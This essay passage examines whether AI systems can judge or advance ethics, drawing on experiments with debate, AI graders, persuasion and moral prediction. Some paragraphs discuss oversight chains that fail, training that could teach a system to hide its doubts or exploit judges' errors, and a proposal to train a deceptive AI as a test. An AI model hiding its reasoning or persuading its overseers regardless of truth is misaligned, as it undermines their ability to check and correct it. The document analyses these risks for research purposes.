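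Most experiments on debate use factual questions, because researchers can then score the judges' answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser who argued for one answer did not help.

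AI systems would be the judges on the upper rungs of the ladder. In the same experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That drop could be due to chance. In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI systems imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

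Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested debate on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, with a weaker AI system as judge. They looked for bias in the judge's choices because they had no right answers to score against. When the debaters took turns, the judge usually favoured the one that spoke second. When they argued simultaneously, it chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever systems were debating. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior opinions played a large part, although one side may simply have had the better case.

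### AI systems as judges of philosophical argument

Cooper and colleagues also had AI systems grade the critiques. One of the positions was a joke proof that facts alone can establish a moral duty. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique's objection was that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true. Three experts gave the critique overall grades of 0, 0 and 0.05, and Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

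The best AI judge in that study, GPT-5, did better than this but still fell short of the experts. On the 52 critiques, its grades differed from the experts' final average by 0.169 on a combined scale. The experts' own first grades differed from it by 0.081 to 0.127, though they had an advantage because they helped set that average.

AI judges have since improved. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) enlarged the dataset to 1,461 arguments and combined it with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score in August 2026, 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. The argument-grading score is the correlation between the AI's overall grades and the experts' average, multiplied by 100 (Epoch AI). Its ceiling is about 85 because the experts' grades are noisy. The researchers loosely expect AI systems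 to approach it around August 2027.

An AI judge that reached that ceiling could take over much of the philosophers' grading. But the test can't show that a system judges better than the philosophers, because a system that noticed a flaw they had all missed would lose marks for it.

Agreement between AI judges is weaker evidence still. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), two AI judges assessed how well AI systems defended their reasoning on 200 dilemmas, and agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. However, most systems rarely failed, and two judges that passed nearly every defence would also agree most of the time.

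### Errors that pass from rung to rung

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels, without human judges. The model wrote eight arguments at a time and compared every pair, and the training rewarded the arguments it preferred. Its preferences were reasonable before training. When its choice between two human-written arguments didn't depend on their order, it matched human ratings 78.5% of the time.

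Training made the model more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often, and reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous moral cases, down from 14.3%. But its moral judgment didn't improve. It chose the right moral for a fable 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%, and in everyday disputes it was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story. It also became a less reliable grader. Swapping the order of two human-written arguments reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. This is a problem for a plan in which each generation has to grade the next, although a larger model with separate graders might do better.

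Even careful graders can drift. Suppose each generation's grades have a correlation of 0.9 with those of the generation before, and each generation adds new errors unrelated to earlier ones. The correlation with the philosophers' own grades is then 0.9⁵, or 0.59, after five generations and 0.35 after ten. Under the plan, later graders are supposed to depart from the philosophers by grading better than they did, so a low correlation doesn't show whether the grades have improved or got worse.

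A bias can also grow from one generation of AI to the next. If philosophers slightly overrate neat arguments, the first AI graders may learn to do the same, and then train their successors to write even neater ones. Philosophers could regrade a sample from every generation with help from AI critics, but they would probably miss a bias they had introduced themselves.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models a similar chain, in which each system that passes inspection helps oversee a stronger one. It measures ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher scores about 91% of the available points. When the overseen system was 400 points ahead of its overseer, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games. Success rates were lower against stronger systems. These games have clear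 winners, so the figures don't carry over to ethics, but they suggest that a chain of trusted judges can fail quite often.

### Agreement between separately trained systems

Bentham's Bulldog suggests checking the ladder by training several different AI systems. If the systems are finding the truth, they should reach the same answers, so people could trust them where they agree and stay unsure about the rest.

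How strongly this agreement supports an answer depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose one of the four familiar answers about a child's refusal is correct, and two AI systems each independently have a 60% chance of choosing it and are otherwise equally likely to choose any of the three wrong answers. Both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. When both are wrong, they choose the same answer a third of the time, which is about 5% of all cases. When they agree, they are therefore right about 87% of the time.

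Real AI systems share more mistakes than this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another. At the 60% rate, the two systems in the example are right in 79% of the cases where they agree. On a harder question, where each has a 40% chance of being right, that figure falls to 43%, so their agreement is more likely to be a shared mistake than a correct answer. The study also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, which suggests the problem could get worse as systems become more capable.

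*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to make rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. On one dataset, averaging 15 models didn't reduce their bias at all, though it would have cut it almost fourfold if their errors had been independent. Training on similar texts could explain the shared errors, but so could something about the questions themselves.

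AI systems that learned from the same books could share a moral blind spot. Their agreement would be better evidence that an answer is right if developers had trained them on texts from very different moral traditions, or if they reached the answer from conflicting premises.

### Kantians and utilitarians who never converge

Good reasoners might also disagree. For example, one excellent AI philosopher might argue on Kantian grounds that overriding the sixteen-year-old who refuses a third round of chemotherapy would fail to respect her as someone who can make her own choices. Another might take a utilitarian approach and weigh the years she might gain against the suffering the treatment would cause. Each can answer the other's objections without contradicting itself, so a grader who scores only their reasoning could give both top marks at every rung.

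Bentham's Bulldog raises this worry too and offers two replies. One is that people with enough skill in philosophy may be able to see that some moral theories are true, just as people with enough skill in biology can see that evolution is true. But biologists also had fossils and experiments. Carlsmith points out that ethics never provides this kind of feedback, and that even a consensus may be wrong.

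The other reply is that people already know many things they could not have learned from consistency alone. They know that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false memories in place, though that story is consistent. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers have also learned that average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average wellbeing, is mistaken. It implies that in a world where everyone is in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony is an improvement. This is good reason to think that careful reasoners can eliminate some theories, but weaker evidence that they can choose between the best ones left, such as Kantianism and other forms of utilitarianism.

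Bentham's Bulldog gives "maybe 60% odds" that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't say when. The estimate covers every route, not just the ladder. Bentham's Bulldog calls a different plan arguably the most promising, namely Carl Shulman's proposal to choose reasoning methods by their record on checkable questions. Even if AI systems never find the right answers, Bentham's Bulldog thinks they will probably get closer than humans do.

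## The view that nothing yet separates a correct answer from a persuasive one

The escalating ladder depends on philosophers recognising reasoning that is better than their own. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, thinks nobody can yet explain what they would be recognising. An argument that convinces a philosopher may be correct, or it may only be the kind that convinces philosophers. Mathematicians have a procedure for telling the two apart, but Dai sees none in philosophy. He worries that AI systems will learn to write whatever convinces.

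### Debates that nobody knows how to finish

A mathematical proof can take centuries to find, but once it is written down, other people can check it line by line. Scientists have experiments and a fairly good theory of how a result should change their confidence in a hypothesis. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai argues that philosophers have nothing comparable. Each argument can be met with a counterargument, and no fixed number of rounds may always be enough. He calls what is missing metaphilosophy, meaning an understanding of philosophical reasoning as good as our understanding of mathematical reasoning.

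Dai compares philosophy to a kind of computer that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described. An ordinary program stops once it has printed its answer, but this computer can go back and change what it has printed. It counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the final output is right. It gives no signal when it has made its last change, so someone reading the output can't tell whether it is final. The paediatrician who gave up the sliding scale is in the same position, because he can't know whether another case will overturn his new principle.

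Dai thinks philosophy may be able to solve any problem, though painfully slowly, and he points out that philosophers helped work out the methods that made science and mathematics faster. But he worries about copying a process that nobody understands.

### What happens when AI systems learn from human judges

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in light of past arguments. Evaluation looks like the easiest part to copy. Developers could train a scoring model on philosophers' grades, then search for the arguments that score highest. He thinks this might work but sees no grounds for confidence. A system would have few examples of how good new ideas arise, and changes in how people propose and evaluate ideas happen inside their heads. After two years on an ethics committee, a nurse may give no weight to a kind of argument that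 used to impress her, without being able to say when she changed. A model trained on her early grades would still score that kind of argument highly.

Training also makes the selection effect worse, because a system can learn to exploit any mistake that the judges make regularly. If analogies about frightened children sway the judges too easily, the system will produce more and more of those analogies.

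Judges can also penalise sound arguments that they don't want to hear. For example, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* points out that AI safety developers want a system to be confident that it should do what humans want, while careful philosophical reasoning might cast doubt on this. Training might then suppress the reasoning or teach the system to hide its doubts.

The same problem came up in a discussion of OpenAI's plans. Leike (2022), then the company's head of alignment, explained why he was optimistic about using AI systems to do much of the research on making AI safe. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes and doubts one of his premises, that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it". When Dai asked about the parts of that research that involve philosophy, Leike replied that he was less optimistic, because philosophy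 is often much harder to evaluate and he wasn't sure that evaluating it is always easier than producing it. He could easily picture a charismatic AI-written manifesto that was very persuasive and very difficult to refute. This was a significant concession because his plan relied on evaluation being the easy part, although he expected the list of new philosophical problems that people must solve to avoid the worst risks to be short.

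Michael Dickens, who ran the small test of Claude's impossibility proofs, worries that training AI systems to be better at philosophy might also make them better at persuading people of false positions. People would struggle to notice because it is hard to tell whether a philosophical position is correct. He is happy to use existing systems for the much more limited task of writing formal proofs. His worry applies directly to the second step of the ladder.

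### Dai's list of ways out

*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) starts from the premise that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Dai lists five ways this could happen:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy and program that in, so that AI can solve the problems on its own.
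3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulations of people to solve the problems.
4. Humanity agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before colonising space, and spends thousands or millions of years in a long reflection.
5. AI systems stay corrigible, meaning that they continue to accept correction from their users. Enough users care about getting philosophy right, the systems keep those users safe until they succeed, and nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime.

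The ladder is a version of the third. Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong with each of the five, because companies and countries compete, coordination is difficult, and people are easy to mislead. One reader called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that if people work on a problem for a long time and every plausible approach looks difficult, that is some evidence that the problem is difficult. This seems fair, although there may be approaches beyond these five.

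Another reader expected corrigible AI to be enough, as long as its overseers are cautious and care about philosophy. Dai objected that the AI would have to ask them questions, which could change their values. If an AI system asked a hospital committee forty questions about when a child's life is worth prolonging, the choice and order of the questions could shift the committee's views even if nobody intended it. The reader suggested that overseers could first use AI to work out which questions are safe. But deciding what counts as corrupting someone's values rather than improving them is itself a philosophical problem. Dai doubts that AI will be much help with such problems unless people make progress on metaphilosophy first.

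He accepts a significant chance that people will get lucky and the philosophy needed for a good future will turn out to be fairly easy, but he doesn't want to rely on it. In Forethought's 2026 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, which also covered AI "superpersuasion", he was still discussing whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI with such questions.

### How persuasive AI systems are

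Dai's argument would matter less if AI systems were poor persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test against skilled humans, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human or AI. A comparison group discussed a non-political topic with an AI system.

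The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuader | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
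|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best crowd workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to crowd workers or debaters, depending on the group.

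In the fourth experiment, an AI system and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up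 barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

These conversations were openly argumentative. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested less overt persuasion on 3,160 registered voters in three American states. The voters used the researchers' chatbot for ordinary tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their views.

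Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Measured as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could easily be chance. The covert effect was small partly because 40% of that group never encountered the argument. But even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. People also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

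### What this means for someone judging an ethical argument

The covert result is reassuring about elections but much less so about judges, because a judge reads a sustained case about a single question, which is close to what the people in the open conversation did. An ethicist who spends two months using a slightly slanted chatbot for her email will probably reach the committee room with her views on children's refusals intact, but the case she then reads in the file could sway her.

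In the open conversations, people who supported a basic income moved 0.42 standard deviations against it, and opponents moved 0.22 towards it. If the policy is clearly good or clearly bad, one of these groups moved away from the truth. Both could have moved closer to it if the right attitude is somewhere in the middle, but the chatbot's instructions didn't depend on which attitude was right.

Knowing more about an issue doesn't seem to offer much protection against AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. Because these figures measure only AI's advantage over humans, they don't show how far it would have shifted an expert's opinion. Participants in these experiments reported what they thought of a policy after a quarter of an hour. None took part as an ethicist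 or had to grade an argument. The experts who graded philosophical critiques had a very different task, and no comparable experiment has tested whether a skilled AI persuader could mislead them.

A persuasive argument can also be correct. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI systems reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, and most people would count that as persuasion towards the truth. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems talked people into conspiracy theories. So when an argument changes someone's mind, that isn't evidence that the argument is bad, but it may not be much evidence that it is good either.

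A committee's approval is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when correct answers convince the committee much more often than incorrect ones do. Suppose 20% of the new answers that reach a committee are correct, and that when the answers are written plainly, 60% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones convince it. An answer that convinces the committee then has a 43% chance of being correct. Now suppose an AI system makes the strongest possible case for every answer, and this convinces the committee of 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones. The chance falls to 27%. The committee accepts more correct answers than before, but its approval is weaker evidence that any one of them is correct. If correct and incorrect answers convinced it equally often, its approval would provide no evidence of correctness.

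The effect of persuasion fades with time. In the British policy experiments, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A committee that votes again after six months would be less influenced by whatever it read first. But people also forget good arguments, so an answer that has lost its appeal isn't necessarily wrong.

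### Whether people have learned any philosophy

One reply to Dai is that people already know some philosophy, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that whatever allows them to know it can plausibly be mimicked in AI. Dai agrees that humanity makes philosophical progress over the long run, so the disagreement is about whether developers can copy an ability that nobody can describe. They have already done so with English, which language models write fluently although nobody has written down all its rules. However, any fluent reader can spot a bad English sentence, while it is disputed whether people can reliably spot bad philosophy. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) presents the philosopher Williamson's rival view that philosophy's methods are not so different from those of science, although its author thinks Dai is more likely to be right.

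One reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with each other and with people reasoning under good conditions. An answer would pass if most of the models rated it acceptable and not disastrous, even if they gave different answers themselves. This test suits a hospital committee, which mostly needs to avoid terrible policies. Dai replied that all the models could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test for because nobody has thought of them.

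A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), a post in which Dai asked why almost nobody else works on the problem, was more sceptical. The commenter thought that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai said he had considered this possibility. If it is true, no hidden standard separates correct answers from persuasive ones. But as another commenter pointed out, people would then have even more reason to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing the work to AI. Even a committee that equates correctness with its own considered approval would object to approving an answer because it arrived in 294-word pieces.

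### Limiting persuasion

Even without a theory of good philosophy, people can make it harder for a bad argument to win. The simplest precaution is to hide who wrote the answer, but the evidence on labels is mixed. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages were equally persuasive whether they were labelled as the work of AI or of a human expert, though most participants believed the labels. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to the opposing side's message when they thought AI had written it. Hiding the source stops judges from favouring or penalising an answer because of its author, but it doesn't weaken the argument itself. AI systems outperformed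 human debaters even when participants didn't know who was writing.

Restricting the format has better support, since shorter and slower messages eliminated AI's lead over the coached debaters. A committee could require every answer to fit on one page as a list of numbered steps, and have someone check the factual claims before any judge reads them. But participants felt they had learned less from the restricted AI system, and a strict word limit is hardest on unfamiliar ideas such as standing-to-be-wrong, which takes a paragraph just to explain, while the case for the age limit fits in a sentence. The restricted system was also still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so a bad argument could easily win.

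Judges should also hear the best opposing case. The persuaders in both studies had no opponent, so the results show how a skilled advocate affects a judge who hears no one else. In the experiments on little-known scientific developments, debate improved people's accuracy more than a single adviser did. An equally capable system must prepare the opposing case, with the same space and time. Even then, one side may be easier to argue. The covert chatbot slipped in points for a basic income more easily than points against it, but that difference is little evidence of whether the policy is a good idea.

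A committee can measure how much the advocate matters by copying part of the basic-income experiment. It splits its judges at random and gives half of them an AI system's best case for the new answer and the other half its best case against. Everyone votes before seeing the other side. If 70% of the first group and 65% of the second accept the answer, the advocacy made little difference. If the figures are 70% and 30%, most judges sided with whichever case they read. A small gap doesn't prove that the answer is correct, because all the judges may share a bias, but a large gap is a good reason not to rely on a vote taken after judges have read only one side's case.

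## The view that a method should be tested first on questions with known answers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of advanced AI, has proposed trusting an ethical answer because of the method that produced it, whether or not anyone finds the answer convincing. People already trust weather forecasters this way, because they can see whether it rained even though few can follow the equations. Shulman wants to find out which ways of reasoning succeed on questions people can check, then apply them to questions people can't.

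### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Bentham's Bulldog calls this "the Carl plan" and describes it roughly as follows:

1. Developers train several extremely capable AI systems, each with its own rules for forming beliefs. The rules might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, in whether they favour simple theories or close fit to the data, and in whether they trust judgments about particular cases more than general principles.
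2. Researchers test the systems on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They put ethical questions to the systems with the best records, and trust the answers.

Many of the rules Shulman mentioned in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours come from scientific practice. For example, researchers who announce their hypothesis before collecting data can't invent one afterwards to fit the results. By his account, perhaps half the studies in prestigious journals replicate, while studies that journals accepted based on the plan alone have held up about as well as they should. He wants as few rules as possible, because a long enough list could dictate an answer to every question. He would also train an AI system to deceive people while obeying the rules, to see whether any deception gets through. This partly answers the worry about persuasive AI, but researchers can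 catch a deception only if they know the truth.

Suppose two systems give different answers about the sixteen-year-old who refuses a third round of chemotherapy. The first follows the rule that a simple theory outweighs a strong intuition, so it keeps the sliding scale and gives her refusal almost no weight. The second keeps its strongest intuitions even when they complicate its theory, and it gives her refusal substantial weight. If the first system has the better record in physics, the plan favours its answer about the girl. But simplicity may be a good guide in physics for reasons that don't apply to decisions about a child's treatment.

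How much the plan achieves depends on how well skill on checkable questions carries over to ethics. Suppose researchers test 100 sets of rules, and both skills follow a bell curve. If the tests are accurate, the best set will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the checkable questions. If the two skills have a correlation of 0.5, we should expect that set to be 1.25 standard deviations above average in ethics. At a correlation of 0.1, that falls to 0.25. At −0.2, we should expect it to be half a standard deviation below average, so the researchers would do better to pick at random. Nobody can measure the correlation directly, because that would require reliable scores in ethics.

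Bentham's Bulldog's worry about mistaken starting points applies here too, because a good record in physics doesn't show that a system has the right moral intuitions. But a superintelligent system might avoid some errors in human intuition, such as neglecting the scale of a disaster because we can't picture it. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of several systems with good records, so that the result doesn't depend on one system's quirks.

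### Philosophy as one science among others

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy differs from the other sciences much less than most people, including most philosophers, believe. On his view, a philosopher who asks what time is wants to know about time, just as a physicist does, and not about the word or concept. He argues that other proposed differences misdescribe philosophy, misdescribe the sciences or are too slight to matter. If he is right, a high correlation is more likely, because AI systems that can automate mathematics and natural science should be able to automate philosophy too.

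Shulman has told Wei Dai that AI could cheaply apply cross-examination, test sets and forecasting to every kind of question, including philosophical ones, and that he expects this to bring people's views together. Dai, who thinks nobody yet understands how philosophical reasoning works, finds this hard to believe. He thinks it would be suspicious if the same methods worked as well in philosophy as in other fields, because people seem to make progress in them in such different ways.

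A reader asked Dai whether good scientists and good philosophers think so differently, given that Dai is good at both cryptography and philosophy. Dai replied that cryptography is full of intelligent, careful people, most of whom are not particularly good philosophers. Both the reader and Dai relied on impressions. Most cryptographers have had little practice at philosophy, so their weakness in it may not show much about whether skill in cryptography carries over to philosophy.

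Another reason for caution is that some rules may work in science only because experiments catch their mistakes. "Bet on the simplest theory" is a good rule for a chemist who will find out next month if she was wrong, but an ethics committee that follows it may never learn whether it chose the wrong answer.

### Predicting what philosophers and societies came to accept

Some of Shulman's test questions are much less tidy than a maths problem. One is whether a system with all the data available in 1900 could have forecast quantum mechanics or modern AI. Forecasters in 1900 had no decisive evidence, but people now know the answers. Researchers can test a system on ethics in the same way, by hiding later history from it and asking what came next.

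Hendrycks and colleagues suggested doing this with philosophy papers. A model would read them in order of publication and predict each one's impact on the literature, as a way of estimating its quality. But influential papers can be wrong. Logical positivism, roughly the doctrine that a statement is meaningful only if logic or observation could settle it, was very influential in the 1930s, and Bentham's Bulldog now lists its falsehood among the things philosophers plausibly know. A model that predicted impact perfectly would have rated the influential positivist papers highly.

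Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a test based on changes in moral values. They collected 38 gigabytes of mostly English text written between 1221 and 2022 and sorted it by century. They trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on each century's texts, producing 18 models to represent the people of nine centuries. They put about 5,000 moral questions to these models and summarised the answers on 19 scales, such as honesty and group loyalty.

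In the test, an AI system moves through the centuries in order and learns from each stand-in's answers. It has three tasks:

- **Follow:** match the values of the current century.
- **Predict:** come as close as possible to the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** influence the stand-in as well as learn from it, without holding it back from the values that later centuries reached.

The simplest method copies each century's values in turn, while other methods continue a trend. Suppose the seventeenth-century stand-in ranks answer A above answer B, scored as +1, and the eighteenth-century one ranks B above A, scored as −1. The score has dropped by 2, so a straight line gives −3 for the nineteenth century, and the system trains three times on the comparison with B ranked above A.

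The table gives the scores on the prediction task, where 45 is perfect. Each score is for the better of two variants. DPO trains a system directly on preferences between answers, while RLHF first trains a separate scoring model on them.

| Method | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Copy each century's values | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Continue a straight line for one century | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Continue a curve for two centuries | 30.1 | 29.5 |

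Simple copying with DPO, which involves no prediction, scored highest. Extrapolation helped with RLHF, but not enough to beat it. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and found that their models of past centuries reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. On some basic moral scales, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. Those values may have been stable over time, or the models may have kept modern values.

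There is good reason to suspect the second explanation. Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text before the researchers trained it on medieval texts, and they used another modern model to put those texts into modern English. When they asked the thirteenth-century model how God and the king are related, it began one sentence with "In many monarchies", which sounds more like an encyclopedia than a medieval person.

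A separate problem is that a system scores well for being close to later values, whatever those are, even though Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. If a society had become crueller over a century, a system that predicted this and adopted the cruelty would have scored well.

They also point out that new concepts seem to have driven much of history's moral progress, and that trends are little help in predicting when such concepts will appear. This matters for judging new answers because a trend might help us predict that doctors will give more weight to children's refusals, but it wouldn't give us the idea of standing-to-be-wrong.

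Shulman himself warned that large-scale history provides very few independent tests. A system that has learned from its mistakes about quantum mechanics also gets a hint about nuclear weapons. In ethics, a system that has learned that the campaign against slavery succeeded can guess how the campaign for women's votes turned out. Thousands of questions about moral history might therefore test only a handful of separate developments.

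### Models trained only on old text

Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1900 doesn't solve the problem of leaked knowledge. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions don't reliably remove what a model has learned about later events, especially when those events are only indirectly connected to the question. A model might avoid mentioning that women won the vote but still be influenced by knowing that countries later elected women as prime ministers.

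Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. The model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) has a cutoff of 1913, and its prediction error is about 30% higher on later text than on earlier text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how badly it predicted the wording. Its predictions were worse for events after its cutoff, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s.

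Even talkie was trained on some text from after the period it was meant to cover. The filter missed some books with modern introductions or wrong dates, so the model has a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to help train it to hold a conversation, which gave it some modern traits.

Levine and colleagues didn't test whether talkie could foresee moral change. Yakura and colleagues used it for moral questions, but to study living people. Their 240 participants talked either to talkie or to a modern model, then guessed how it would judge morally contested situations. Talking to talkie made people less likely to think the past was more moral than the present.

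A direct successor to ProgressGym could give a model like talkie the moral arguments of 1930 and ask which ones most people would accept by 2000. For example, it could ask whether doctors would routinely seek sick children's agreement. With less leakage, a good score would be real evidence that the model can foresee changes in moral opinion. But it wouldn't show that the model can tell which arguments are right, since a historian can correctly predict that a bad cause will win.

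### Examinations

Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed the philosophy olympiad as a target for AI, by analogy with the mathematics olympiad, which developers were already using. Examiners can usually agree on whether a solution to a maths problem works, but in the philosophy olympiad students write essays, and a jury has to decide how good they are. A high mark would show that a system can impress a jury, so the olympiad has the same weakness as any other test that relies on human judges.

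Other exam questions do have definite answers, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises or whether a description of Kant's view is correct. These questions are closer to ethics than physics is, and a system that often gets them wrong probably shouldn't advise a hospital. Passing is less informative, because even professors with far more philosophical skill than current AI models still disagree about the child's refusal. Bentham's Bulldog places those models above most undergraduates in philosophy but below PhD students.

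### Proofs

Michael Dickens, who tested Claude on impossibility proofs, thinks proofs are the one part of moral philosophy where people can measure success. The mathematics in these proofs is often easier than what undergraduates do routinely. The hard part is finding principles that reveal something new when combined, and an AI system can try many combinations quickly. Dickens suggests having many copies of a model write dozens of proofs and another copy discard any that merely extend known results.

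A well-known conflict in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, shows what such a proof can do. On the scale below, a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, a life at 1 or 2 is barely worth living, and a life at 100 is wonderful.

| World | Who exists | Wellbeing of each person | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
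| B | The same 1,000 people | 101 | | |
| | 999,000 extra people | 1 | 1,100,000 | 1.1 |
| C | The same million people as in B | 2 | 2,000,000 | 2 |

Now take four principles:

- **Addition:** a change is an improvement if it makes everyone who already exists better off and adds only people whose lives are worth living.
- **Equality:** if two worlds contain the same people, the one with more total wellbeing, shared equally, is better.
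- **Transitivity:** if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.
- **Quality:** a million lives barely worth living are not better than a thousand wonderful ones.

Addition makes B better than A, because the original people each gain a point and the extra people have lives worth living. Equality makes C better than B, because the total rises from 1.1 million to 2 million and everyone gets the same share. By transitivity, C is better than A. But by the principle of quality, C is not better than A, so the four principles can't all be true.

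Anyone can check this in a few minutes, but deciding which principle to give up is much harder. People who care only about total wellbeing reject quality and accept that C is better than A, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. People who care about average wellbeing reject addition, because the average falls from 100 to 1.1, but they then have to accept average utilitarianism's strange verdict on worlds full of agony. Others might reject equality because world C has lost the wonderful lives that B still contained. Giving up transitivity may not be enough, since the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved related impossibility results that don't assume it.

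Dickens accepts that AI won't be good at telling people what to do after they find such a conflict. His argument therefore supports AI-written proofs as contributions to ethics, but gives much less support to using proofs to test whom to trust, because a system could prove many such theorems without error and still give up the wrong principle every time.

The contributions may be worth having anyway. Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the philosopher Will MacAskill credits ChatGPT Pro with enormous help on a theory that diversity has value in itself. ChatGPT let him formalise mathematical parts that were beyond his training.

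### Truths that may not fit together

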